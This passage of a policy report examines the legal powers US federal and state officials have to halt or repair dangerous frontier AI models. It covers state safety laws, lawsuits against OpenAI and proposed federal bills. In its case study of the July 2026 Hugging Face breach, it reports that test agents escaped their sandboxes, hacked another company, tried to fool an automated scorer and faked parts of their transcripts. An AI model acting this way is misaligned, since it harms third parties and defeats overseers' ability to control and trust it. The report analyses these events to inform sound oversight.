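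The same pressure might work better on a smaller developer, or when the government wants only a small change, such as a repaired filter. Section 4713 might fit a dangerous flaw well, because "any person" could include an outsider who uses a jailbreak to turn the model against a federal system. Excluding the developer would protect that system, but the public could still buy the model.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could also make some models less safe. Seventeen former national security officials warned that developers might avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Training a model to refuse questions about a virus is "manipulation" in the same sense as training it to refuse surveillance work. The department is unlikely to object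 to most biological safeguards, but the concern has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the government's lawyers later used those refusals against Anthropic.

### The powers compared

The least bad option against the developer with only American customers is probably for the FTC to seek a temporary court order, although the FTC could easily lose. The table assumes that officials want to stop or correct a model within days. "Legal risk" means the chance that a court would reject this use of the power.

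| Power | Speed | Reach over US users | Reach over internal use | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | Days to place an order, longer for a repair | Indirect, since the developer could keep selling the old version | Indirect, by redirecting staff or chips | High |
| IEEPA | Same day once the president has declared an emergency | Little or none | Only where foreign nationals are involved | Moderate for foreign users, high for Americans |
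| Foreign technology rules | Usually months | Yes, for a foreign model | Yes, for American companies using a foreign model | Low for an adversary's model, very high for an American one |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Hours | Yes | Yes | Very high |
| Atomic Energy Act injunction | Days | Yes, for nuclear weapons information | Possibly | High, and no use against other dangers |
| FTC temporary court order | Days to weeks | Yes | Possibly | High for unfairness, lower for a false safety claim |
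| FTC settlement | Months or years | Yes | Yes, if it requires deletion | Low once the company agrees |
| CISA directive | Hours to days | Civilian federal agencies only | None | Low |
| New contract conditions | Months, or days if already in the contract | Only if the contract covers public versions | Only if the contract covers it | Low to moderate |
| Supply chain exclusion | Days | Federal systems and contract work only | None | Moderate while the rehearing request is pending |

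## What state governments can demand and order

State officials can act against a developer even when there is no foreign customer, federal contract or national emergency. Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, and every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce. None of these laws lets a state official order a dangerous model off the market, though a judge might do so at an attorney general's request.

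### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computational operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition includes only incidents in which the model gives expert help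 with a weapon, carries out an attack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from its internal use of its models.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft by a foreign spy agency until someone was hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents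 had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

For the biological example in earlier sections, the most useful clause bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the transcripts contradicted the developer's claim, the attorney general could sue without proving that any customer had relied on the claim. The clause exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

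The developer would also break the law by releasing a model that its own framework required it to withhold. But it could loosen the framework first, because the law only requires it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so a start-up with billions in investment but few sales would have to report incidents but would face no penalty under the statute for hiding one.

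SB 53 does not require an outside audit. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much stronger when the legislature first passed it in 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the bill would have banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths. It would also have required annual independent audits and given the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed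 on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), contains none of these three provisions.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's definitions and duties. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can write rules, including rules that require more reporting, so it could ask for further information after an incident without new legislation.

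Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Nothing in the Act lets the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

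### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law as Public Act 104-0538 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the two main duties, to publish a framework and to hire an auditor, until 1 January 2028.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

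The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency section, which includes following its own framework. It does not test whether the framework is strict enough or whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Even when state officials request the audit report, the developer has to show them only a redacted version.

The audit clause was still an achievement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York lost its version after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the lobbying against the Illinois bill.

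| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| **What developers publish** | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
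| **Outside audit** | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| **Who runs and enforces it** | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| **Main penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
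| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the main duties from 2028 |
| **Power to order a model changed or withdrawn** | None | None | None |

### What attorneys general can demand

State consumer protection laws resemble the one the FTC enforces, and an attorney general who suspects a violation can generally subpoena records before suing. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena demanded records on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats children and older people.

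Like an FTC investigative demand, a state subpoena could probably obtain red-teaming transcripts if the developer had made safety claims to the public, but it would be a poor way to get access to the model itself.

In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's later complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta nevertheless accuses the company of stonewalling, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

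Attorneys general can also ask a company to act voluntarily. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, fifteen of them wrote to the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says they told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show the testing was safe. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could have ignored the demand to stop testing without penalty.

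### The October 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Most of the allegations concern ordinary users. The states say ChatGPT encourages delusions and self-harm, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, while OpenAI presents it as safe. They also accuse the company of creating agents that hacked other businesses, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and is reviewing its misaligned models.

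The states want judges to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, especially with young people, and give up profits it made from young users who were harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want civil penalties and damages. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* adds that they want to stop misleading safety claims, and that some want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

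Some of the suits go much further and ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge might reasonably hesitate to grant this, because no settled test for alignment exists and the court would have to decide whether OpenAI had met the condition.

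California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to dangerous models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public and that its testing is a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

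The nuisance claim could lead to an order about what a developer does inside its own laboratory, even if the developer has deceived nobody. Few federal powers allow that. OpenAI could answer that its agents mainly hurt one company, not a community. It has already complained that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

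### Why lawsuits are slow

California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is fairly quick for a case of this size. The states' litigation against Meta over harm to children began in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and the $18 billion settlement came in August 2026. A frontier developer would probably release several new models in that time.

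The product can change even before a state files its complaint. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune reports that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before then. Elections can also change which officials handle a case. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November, so new officials will inherit two of the eight suits.

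Like the FTC, an attorney general can ask a judge for a quick temporary order at the start of a case. But the state would need convincing evidence of the danger without having seen most of the developer's records, and it would probably need help from federal scientists.

California is currently the best-placed state to order remedial action against a dangerous model, because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Its courts could order a local company to change its own conduct, and the change would protect people everywhere. A court in a state where the developer is not based, such as Idaho, would have more trouble justifying an order that reached beyond that state.

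### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress can pass a statute that expressly preempts, or displaces, state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband grant programme. The order did not repeal any state law, and it apparently did little to deter the states. New York finished amending the RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois passed a stricter law that summer.

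The FRONTIER Act, the House bill to regulate frontier developers nationally, originally would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted.

The bill would have preserved laws of general application and laws protecting minors, so the October suits could mostly have continued. California's nuisance claim would have been more vulnerable because, although it rests on a general law, OpenAI could have argued that a court order about testing was in effect a new state rule on frontier safety.

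On 19 November 2026, Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, released an outline that would replace this bar with "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stronger protections. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

Much would depend on how courts compared state and federal law. A state law might set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but lower penalties. The state could keep its deadline if courts compared the laws clause by clause, but it might lose its entire law if they compared them as a whole.

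### State laws or one national rule

The main argument for state action is that Congress has not acted. Newsom made this argument when he signed SB 53, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts, and Pritzker blamed special interests in Washington, according to the Daily Herald. State officials of both parties want to keep their powers. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

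The industry mostly argues that state AI laws create cost and confusion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of very large companies.

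Lawyers disagree about whether those three laws conflict significantly. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them part of an "emerging patchwork". Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), argues that they already amount to a national framework. The second view seems more accurate, because the definitions are nearly identical and a developer could meet all three incident deadlines by following the shortest. The laws also leave room for a federal system. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard, and Illinois can accept a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

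The argument for a national rule is stronger for emergency orders. Judging a biological or nuclear danger may require classified information that states don't have, and a developer could face contradictory orders if each state could halt a model. But no state has given its officials that power, so Congress could give it to federal officials without displacing states' existing reporting and audit laws.

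## The powers needed to force a fix

If Congress wanted a federal official to be able to halt or repair a dangerous model, it would need to pass a law that defines the danger, gives officials access to the evidence, and sets out how fast they could act, what they could order and how an order would end. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such a system works less well when the agency's capacity, its rules, its inspections or its penalties are weak.

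Existing laws on mines, aircraft, medical devices, cars and banks contain nearly all the parts an AI law would need. But Congress could not copy any of them unchanged, because they deal with physical products and places, or with banks. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, is a good test of what would have to change.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and put the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that were not supposed to connect to the internet or each other. One model was a research prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release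 this model.

The agents got out through a service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet on 8 July and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level control of several server clusters less than 13 hours after first running code inside the company's systems.

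Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were after the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

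The test was part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the package service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

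OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own models until 20 July. By then Hugging Face had announced the breach. It had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A power over releases alone would not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage. It would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part, but an order to repair the public version would have changed nothing because the agents in the test ran without that version's safeguards. Officials with power over internal use could have stopped the tests in late May, on 27 June or on 5 July, if they had known what was happening. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam began pushing for containment rules in the act in August.

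### Defining the danger

A mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" can order everyone out of the affected area. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act defines such a danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. This definition is useful because it compares how fast the harm could happen with how fast it could be fixed. On 5 July OpenAI's agents were already taking over systems faster than staff could close the gaps, so a similar test would have justified a halt. The reference to physical harm would have to change, because the agents threatened other people's computers and not their lives.

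Imminence is harder to show in the biological example from earlier sections, because the harm depends on whether a capable criminal decides to use the model, and nobody can say when that will happen. Medical device law has a looser standard than imminence. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must order a company to stop distributing a device if there is a "reasonable probability" that it would cause serious harm or death. Vehicle safety regulators can likewise require a recall for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, without waiting for a crash. But engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail, and nobody has comparable figures for how often terrorists would misuse a model.

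A less familiar part of the mine law may fit better. It covers conditions that existing technology cannot correct and that are not yet an imminent danger but might become one if mining continued. A model whose developer cannot reliably stop it from giving weapons advice poses much the same problem. The inspector must first give notice, and the government can close the area only after an investigation and an opportunity for a public hearing.

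The standard for AI should probably combine what the model can do with how easily someone could get past its safeguards, since experts can test both. For a model used internally, the second factor would be how easily the model itself could get past the company's controls. Congress could then set a higher threshold for an immediate halt than for a slower order to make repairs.

### Getting the evidence

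FDA inspectors have the kind of access that an AI inspector would need. In factories that make drugs or devices, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets them examine "records, files, papers, processes, controls, and facilities" that bear on a violation. They can also inspect the data behind a company's safety studies and the computer systems that hold it. An AI inspector with similar rights could read a developer's raw red-teaming transcripts and check how the developer produced them.

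However, the Act exempts people who make drugs or devices "solely for use in research, teaching, or chemical analysis and not for sale" from this broader inspection. The exemption is sensible for a chemist who makes a few grams of a compound, because a drug in a laboratory freezer can't harm strangers. But a research model on a networked computer can. If Congress copied the exemption into an AI law, the law would exempt the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

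Bank examination is a better precedent for internal models. Federal examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs without suspecting wrongdoing, usually visit at least every 12 or 18 months, and work permanently inside the largest banks. Permanent examiners at a frontier developer could have seen the June and July alarms as they happened. Some of the most important evidence comes from running the model, so these examiners would need different skills from bank examiners and an explicit right to run it.

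Insiders often know about a danger first. Under the mine law in the U.S. Code, miners or their representatives who reasonably believe an imminent danger exists can get an immediate inspection by giving written notice. Under a similar rule, someone on the team that saw the message board in May could have brought in an inspector, even if the company's leaders had not understood the problem.

The outside investigation of the breach was valuable, but its terms show why a right of access matters. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, free computing and six days on its premises. But the company chose the dates that the investigation covered, and the agreed questions did not include how well its safeguards worked or what repairs it was planning. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had already encrypted it and cut off access. Developers are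 right to secure a dangerous model quickly, but an order should also require them to keep a sealed copy that examiners can test under tight security.

Even complete records may not be fully accurate. The investigators estimated that agents had faked parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, examiners would want logs kept on systems the agents could not reach.

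### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can respond to a safety emergency with an order that takes effect immediately, "with or without notice". The FAA must begin a proceeding on the emergency at once. It used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes.

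Laws on consumer products set deadlines for hearing the company's side. The FDA must offer a hearing within 10 days of ordering a device off the market. Food law allows only two days, perhaps because food spoils and people eat it quickly. Cosmetics law first gives the company a chance to stop sales voluntarily. Anthropic got no formal hearing in June 2026. A two-day deadline would be reasonable for a model with many paying customers, since a mistaken order would do a lot of damage in a week.

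Giving a developer the chance to fix a problem voluntarily makes sense when the danger is growing slowly. For example, a few days may be enough to repair a filter that misses some questions about viruses. Waiting for voluntary repairs makes much less sense when agents are already attacking other systems. OpenAI had a chance to make such repairs on 5 July, and they failed within three days. In a case like that, the government should first order the developer to stop the activity, and discuss repairs later.

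Given how quickly the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems, no government order could be fast enough on its own, so the developer has to be able to stop its own models. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A statute could require a procedure like this and give officials control over the restart, which is less urgent. Mining law already gives inspectors similar control after an accident, when the operator needs their approval of its plan to return the affected area to normal.

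*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers a more preventive system, in which developers would need government approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer it online. Requiring approval for training could have covered OpenAI's research model, but a licence for releases would not have. Mark and Scher warn, however, that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. This is a strong objection to approving every training run, since officials would have to judge abilities the model does not have yet. It is a weaker objection to emergency orders, which officials would issue rarely and for a specific model that already exists.

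The company also needs a way to challenge the order. A mine operator can apply to an independent commission within 30 days and later go to court, but neither the commission nor the court may suspend an imminent-danger order while the challenge is pending. Banking law is more favorable to the company. A regulator's temporary order takes effect as soon as the bank receives it, but the bank then has 10 days to ask a federal court to set it aside or suspend it.

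The banking rule seems to suit AI better than the mining rule. A mine inspector can measure the gas in a tunnel, and a mistaken order usually interrupts only one operator's production. Evidence about an AI model is easier to dispute, and an order could disrupt millions of users. A judge should therefore be able to lift an order that lacks evidence, but the model should stay offline until the judge decides.

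### Measures from mild to severe

Officials who could only ban a model might hesitate to act, or might do more damage than the danger justified. Medical device law gives the FDA other options, such as requiring warnings or ordering the company to submit a plan to repair the device, replace it or refund its price. If the company's first two plans are inadequate, the FDA can write the plan itself. The same approach would suit AI, because the developer usually knows its model best but should not be able to delay a fix indefinitely by proposing weak repairs.

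The table lists the main measures for AI. How well they work depends on where the model is, and most do almost nothing once the weights are public.

| Measure | Model served online | Model used only inside the company | Model whose weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Protect against known attacks within hours or days | Can catch agents that exceed their task, if the company also uses them in tests | Users can remove them |
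| Limits on users | Keep out most strangers, but not a dishonest approved user | Reduce the number of staff and agents with access | No effect on existing copies |
| Withdrawal of one function, such as web access | Closes one route to harm and leaves the rest of the product working | Contains agents if the barrier holds | Users can usually restore the function |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Quick, and useful if the earlier version was safer | Quick, but interrupts research | People can keep using the dangerous version |
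| Retraining | May correct the underlying behaviour, but takes weeks or months | Same | Helps only people who switch to the new version |
| Halt to internal use | No effect on customers unless the order also covers them | Stops harm from the company's own agents | Stops only the developer's own use |
| Securing the weights | Makes theft harder but does not stop misuse by customers | Prevents theft and unapproved use | Too late |
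| Deleting the weights | Permanent if the company finds every copy | Same | Removes only the copies that officials can reach |

For the online model in the biological example, officials might start by restricting detailed answers about dangerous viruses to approved scientists, which ordinary customers would hardly notice. If users kept getting around the restriction, the next step would be to roll back to a version that lacked the ability. The model could then be retrained while the older version stayed in service.

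With an internal model, the halt has to come first, and it is hard to complete. OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and reported that it had locked the research models' weights by 23 July. On 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and others derived from it. OpenAI had full knowledge of its own computers, yet four days later it found another saved version from the same family still running. A government order should therefore explicitly cover derived models and saved versions, and require a search for copies.

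The order should also let the people needed for the repair keep working. The mine law lets such workers stay in a closed area, and an AI order could similarly let a few engineers use the model in isolation while they look for the fault. Under the June order against Anthropic, by contrast, the company's foreign engineers lost access along with everyone else.

Deletion should be the last resort, because it destroys the evidence of what went wrong and cannot be undone if officials are wrong. Encrypting the weights and splitting the key between the company and the government would achieve nearly as much. Deletion makes more sense when a company has repeatedly broken its promises or cannot protect the weights from theft.

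Congress has faced a problem like that of open models with medical devices. An FDA recall order may not take a device back from individuals, but it must provide for notice to people at risk. Officials dealing with a dangerous open model could likewise warn likely targets, ask hosting websites to remove copies and urge DNA suppliers to check purchases more carefully. These steps would slow careless users more than determined ones. An order about an open model is only really effective before publication, so officials need to see the model while it is still internal.

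### Proving that a fix works

It is much easier for a company to show that one attack no longer works than to show that the next one will fail. Between 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed shared passwords and blocked the flaws it knew about in its package service, but by 8 July agents had found another way through. On 19 July a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator account, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Because those keys remained, repairing the software would not have been enough.

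OpenAI has since tested its public products' safeguards against the same kind of behaviour. It found that the standard instructions and software around ChatGPT could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitors, which scan the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

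These results are encouraging, but the company ran the tests itself and had used its knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. If it applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain, and one successful agent could share its method with thousands of others.

Filters on online models have become harder to beat. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. An official can reasonably treat seven hours of expert work as an improvement, but not as proof that a model is safe from a well-funded group.

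Removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model has worked less well. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that only 16 steps of further training could undo leading removal methods. This attack requires access to the model's weights, so it matters most for open or stolen models.

Leaving the knowledge out from the start seems to have a longer-lasting effect. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were small by frontier standards. Using filtering as a remedy would mean training a new model, which could take months.

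Car regulators have had a similar problem with software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive while using its Autopilot system. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, after 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Regulators could count crashes to help them judge the update, but the first visible sign that a model's biological safeguards have failed may be an attack.

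Under medical device law, the FDA can reject a repair plan that "will not assure that the unreasonable risk" will be eliminated. No AI developer can give that assurance about a jailbreak, so an AI law with the same wording could keep every suspended model offline forever. But requiring only that the developer test its fix against the one known attack would be too weak.

Outside experts could test the repaired system by attacking it for a fixed number of hours with methods the developer has not seen. They should test the whole product as customers or staff will use it, and also test the model without its filters to learn how much its safety depends on them. For an internal model, they should also look for leftover passwords, accounts and copies. The model could then return to a small group of users under close monitoring before everyone got it back. This process would give officials a defensible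 reason to lift the order, although it would not prove that the model was safe.

Officials also need to record why they allow a model back into use. Congress has told the FDA to develop detailed criteria for judging whether a company has corrected a device effectively, and to document why it ends each recall. Similar records for AI would show other developers what officials expect, and would make it harder for officials to restore a model because its developer has connections in the White House.

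### Lifting the order

Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*, a rail safety emergency order must describe the unsafe condition and "prescribe standards and procedures for obtaining relief", so a company knows from the first day what it must do to have the order lifted. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) criticises the government for lifting the June order against Anthropic without saying what had made the model safe. A rule like the one for railways would have prevented this omission.

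Sexton also wants decisions to block a model to be limited in time, whereas mine safety orders last until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. A fixed limit protects developers from officials who lose interest or use the order as leverage, but a dangerous model should not return to use just because a deadline has passed. Congress could let an order run for perhaps 14 days and require new written findings for each renewal. Officials would then have to keep justifying the order, and a developer that had not fixed its model would not benefit from waiting.

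A regulator can set specific conditions for lifting an order even when the problem is complicated, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. When it lifted the plane's 20-month grounding in November 2020, it published the software changes, wiring changes and pilot training it required before each plane could fly passengers again. An AI developer could not wait 20 months, because its model would be obsolete. That might not matter for a minor model, but even a few months could be close to a permanent ban on a company's main product. The agency would therefore need enough testers to check a repair within days.

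### Penalties

A developer that expects to earn billions of dollars from a model might simply pay a modest fine and keep it running. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving a government AI security regulator a series of responses, from requiring a plan to correct the problem to imposing rising fines and suspending operations. If a company defies a halt, a daily fine tied to its revenue would probably work better than a fixed amount. Under the mine law, a person who willfully disobeys a withdrawal order can go to prison for up to a year. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction if a mine operator disobeys an order, refuses to let inspectors in or withholds records.

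Penalties for the danger itself need more care. A developer that faced a huge fine whenever a test went wrong would have good reason to run fewer tests or withhold the results. While writing their report, Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that harsh treatment of OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. The heaviest penalties should therefore be for hiding an incident, misleading an inspector or restarting a model without permission. A developer that promptly reported a failed test and stopped the model should face little or no penalty, but should still have to pay for any damage its agents did to others.

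## What the bills before Congress would allow

Five bills before Congress would give federal officials new powers over frontier models. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would let a cabinet secretary halt a model. Two others would make government testing compulsory, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw the most advanced systems. Neither chamber had passed any of them by 5 December 2026. All five will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and start over in committee.

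### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the five. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules and receive developers' reports. It would also sort developers into three tiers, and each higher tier would have all the duties of the tier below.

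| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
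| Very large frontier developer | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

The large tier would cover some companies that the state laws mostly do not, such as a start-up that has spent $2 billion but earned only $60 million. But a company with no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent, so no outsider would have to check its work.

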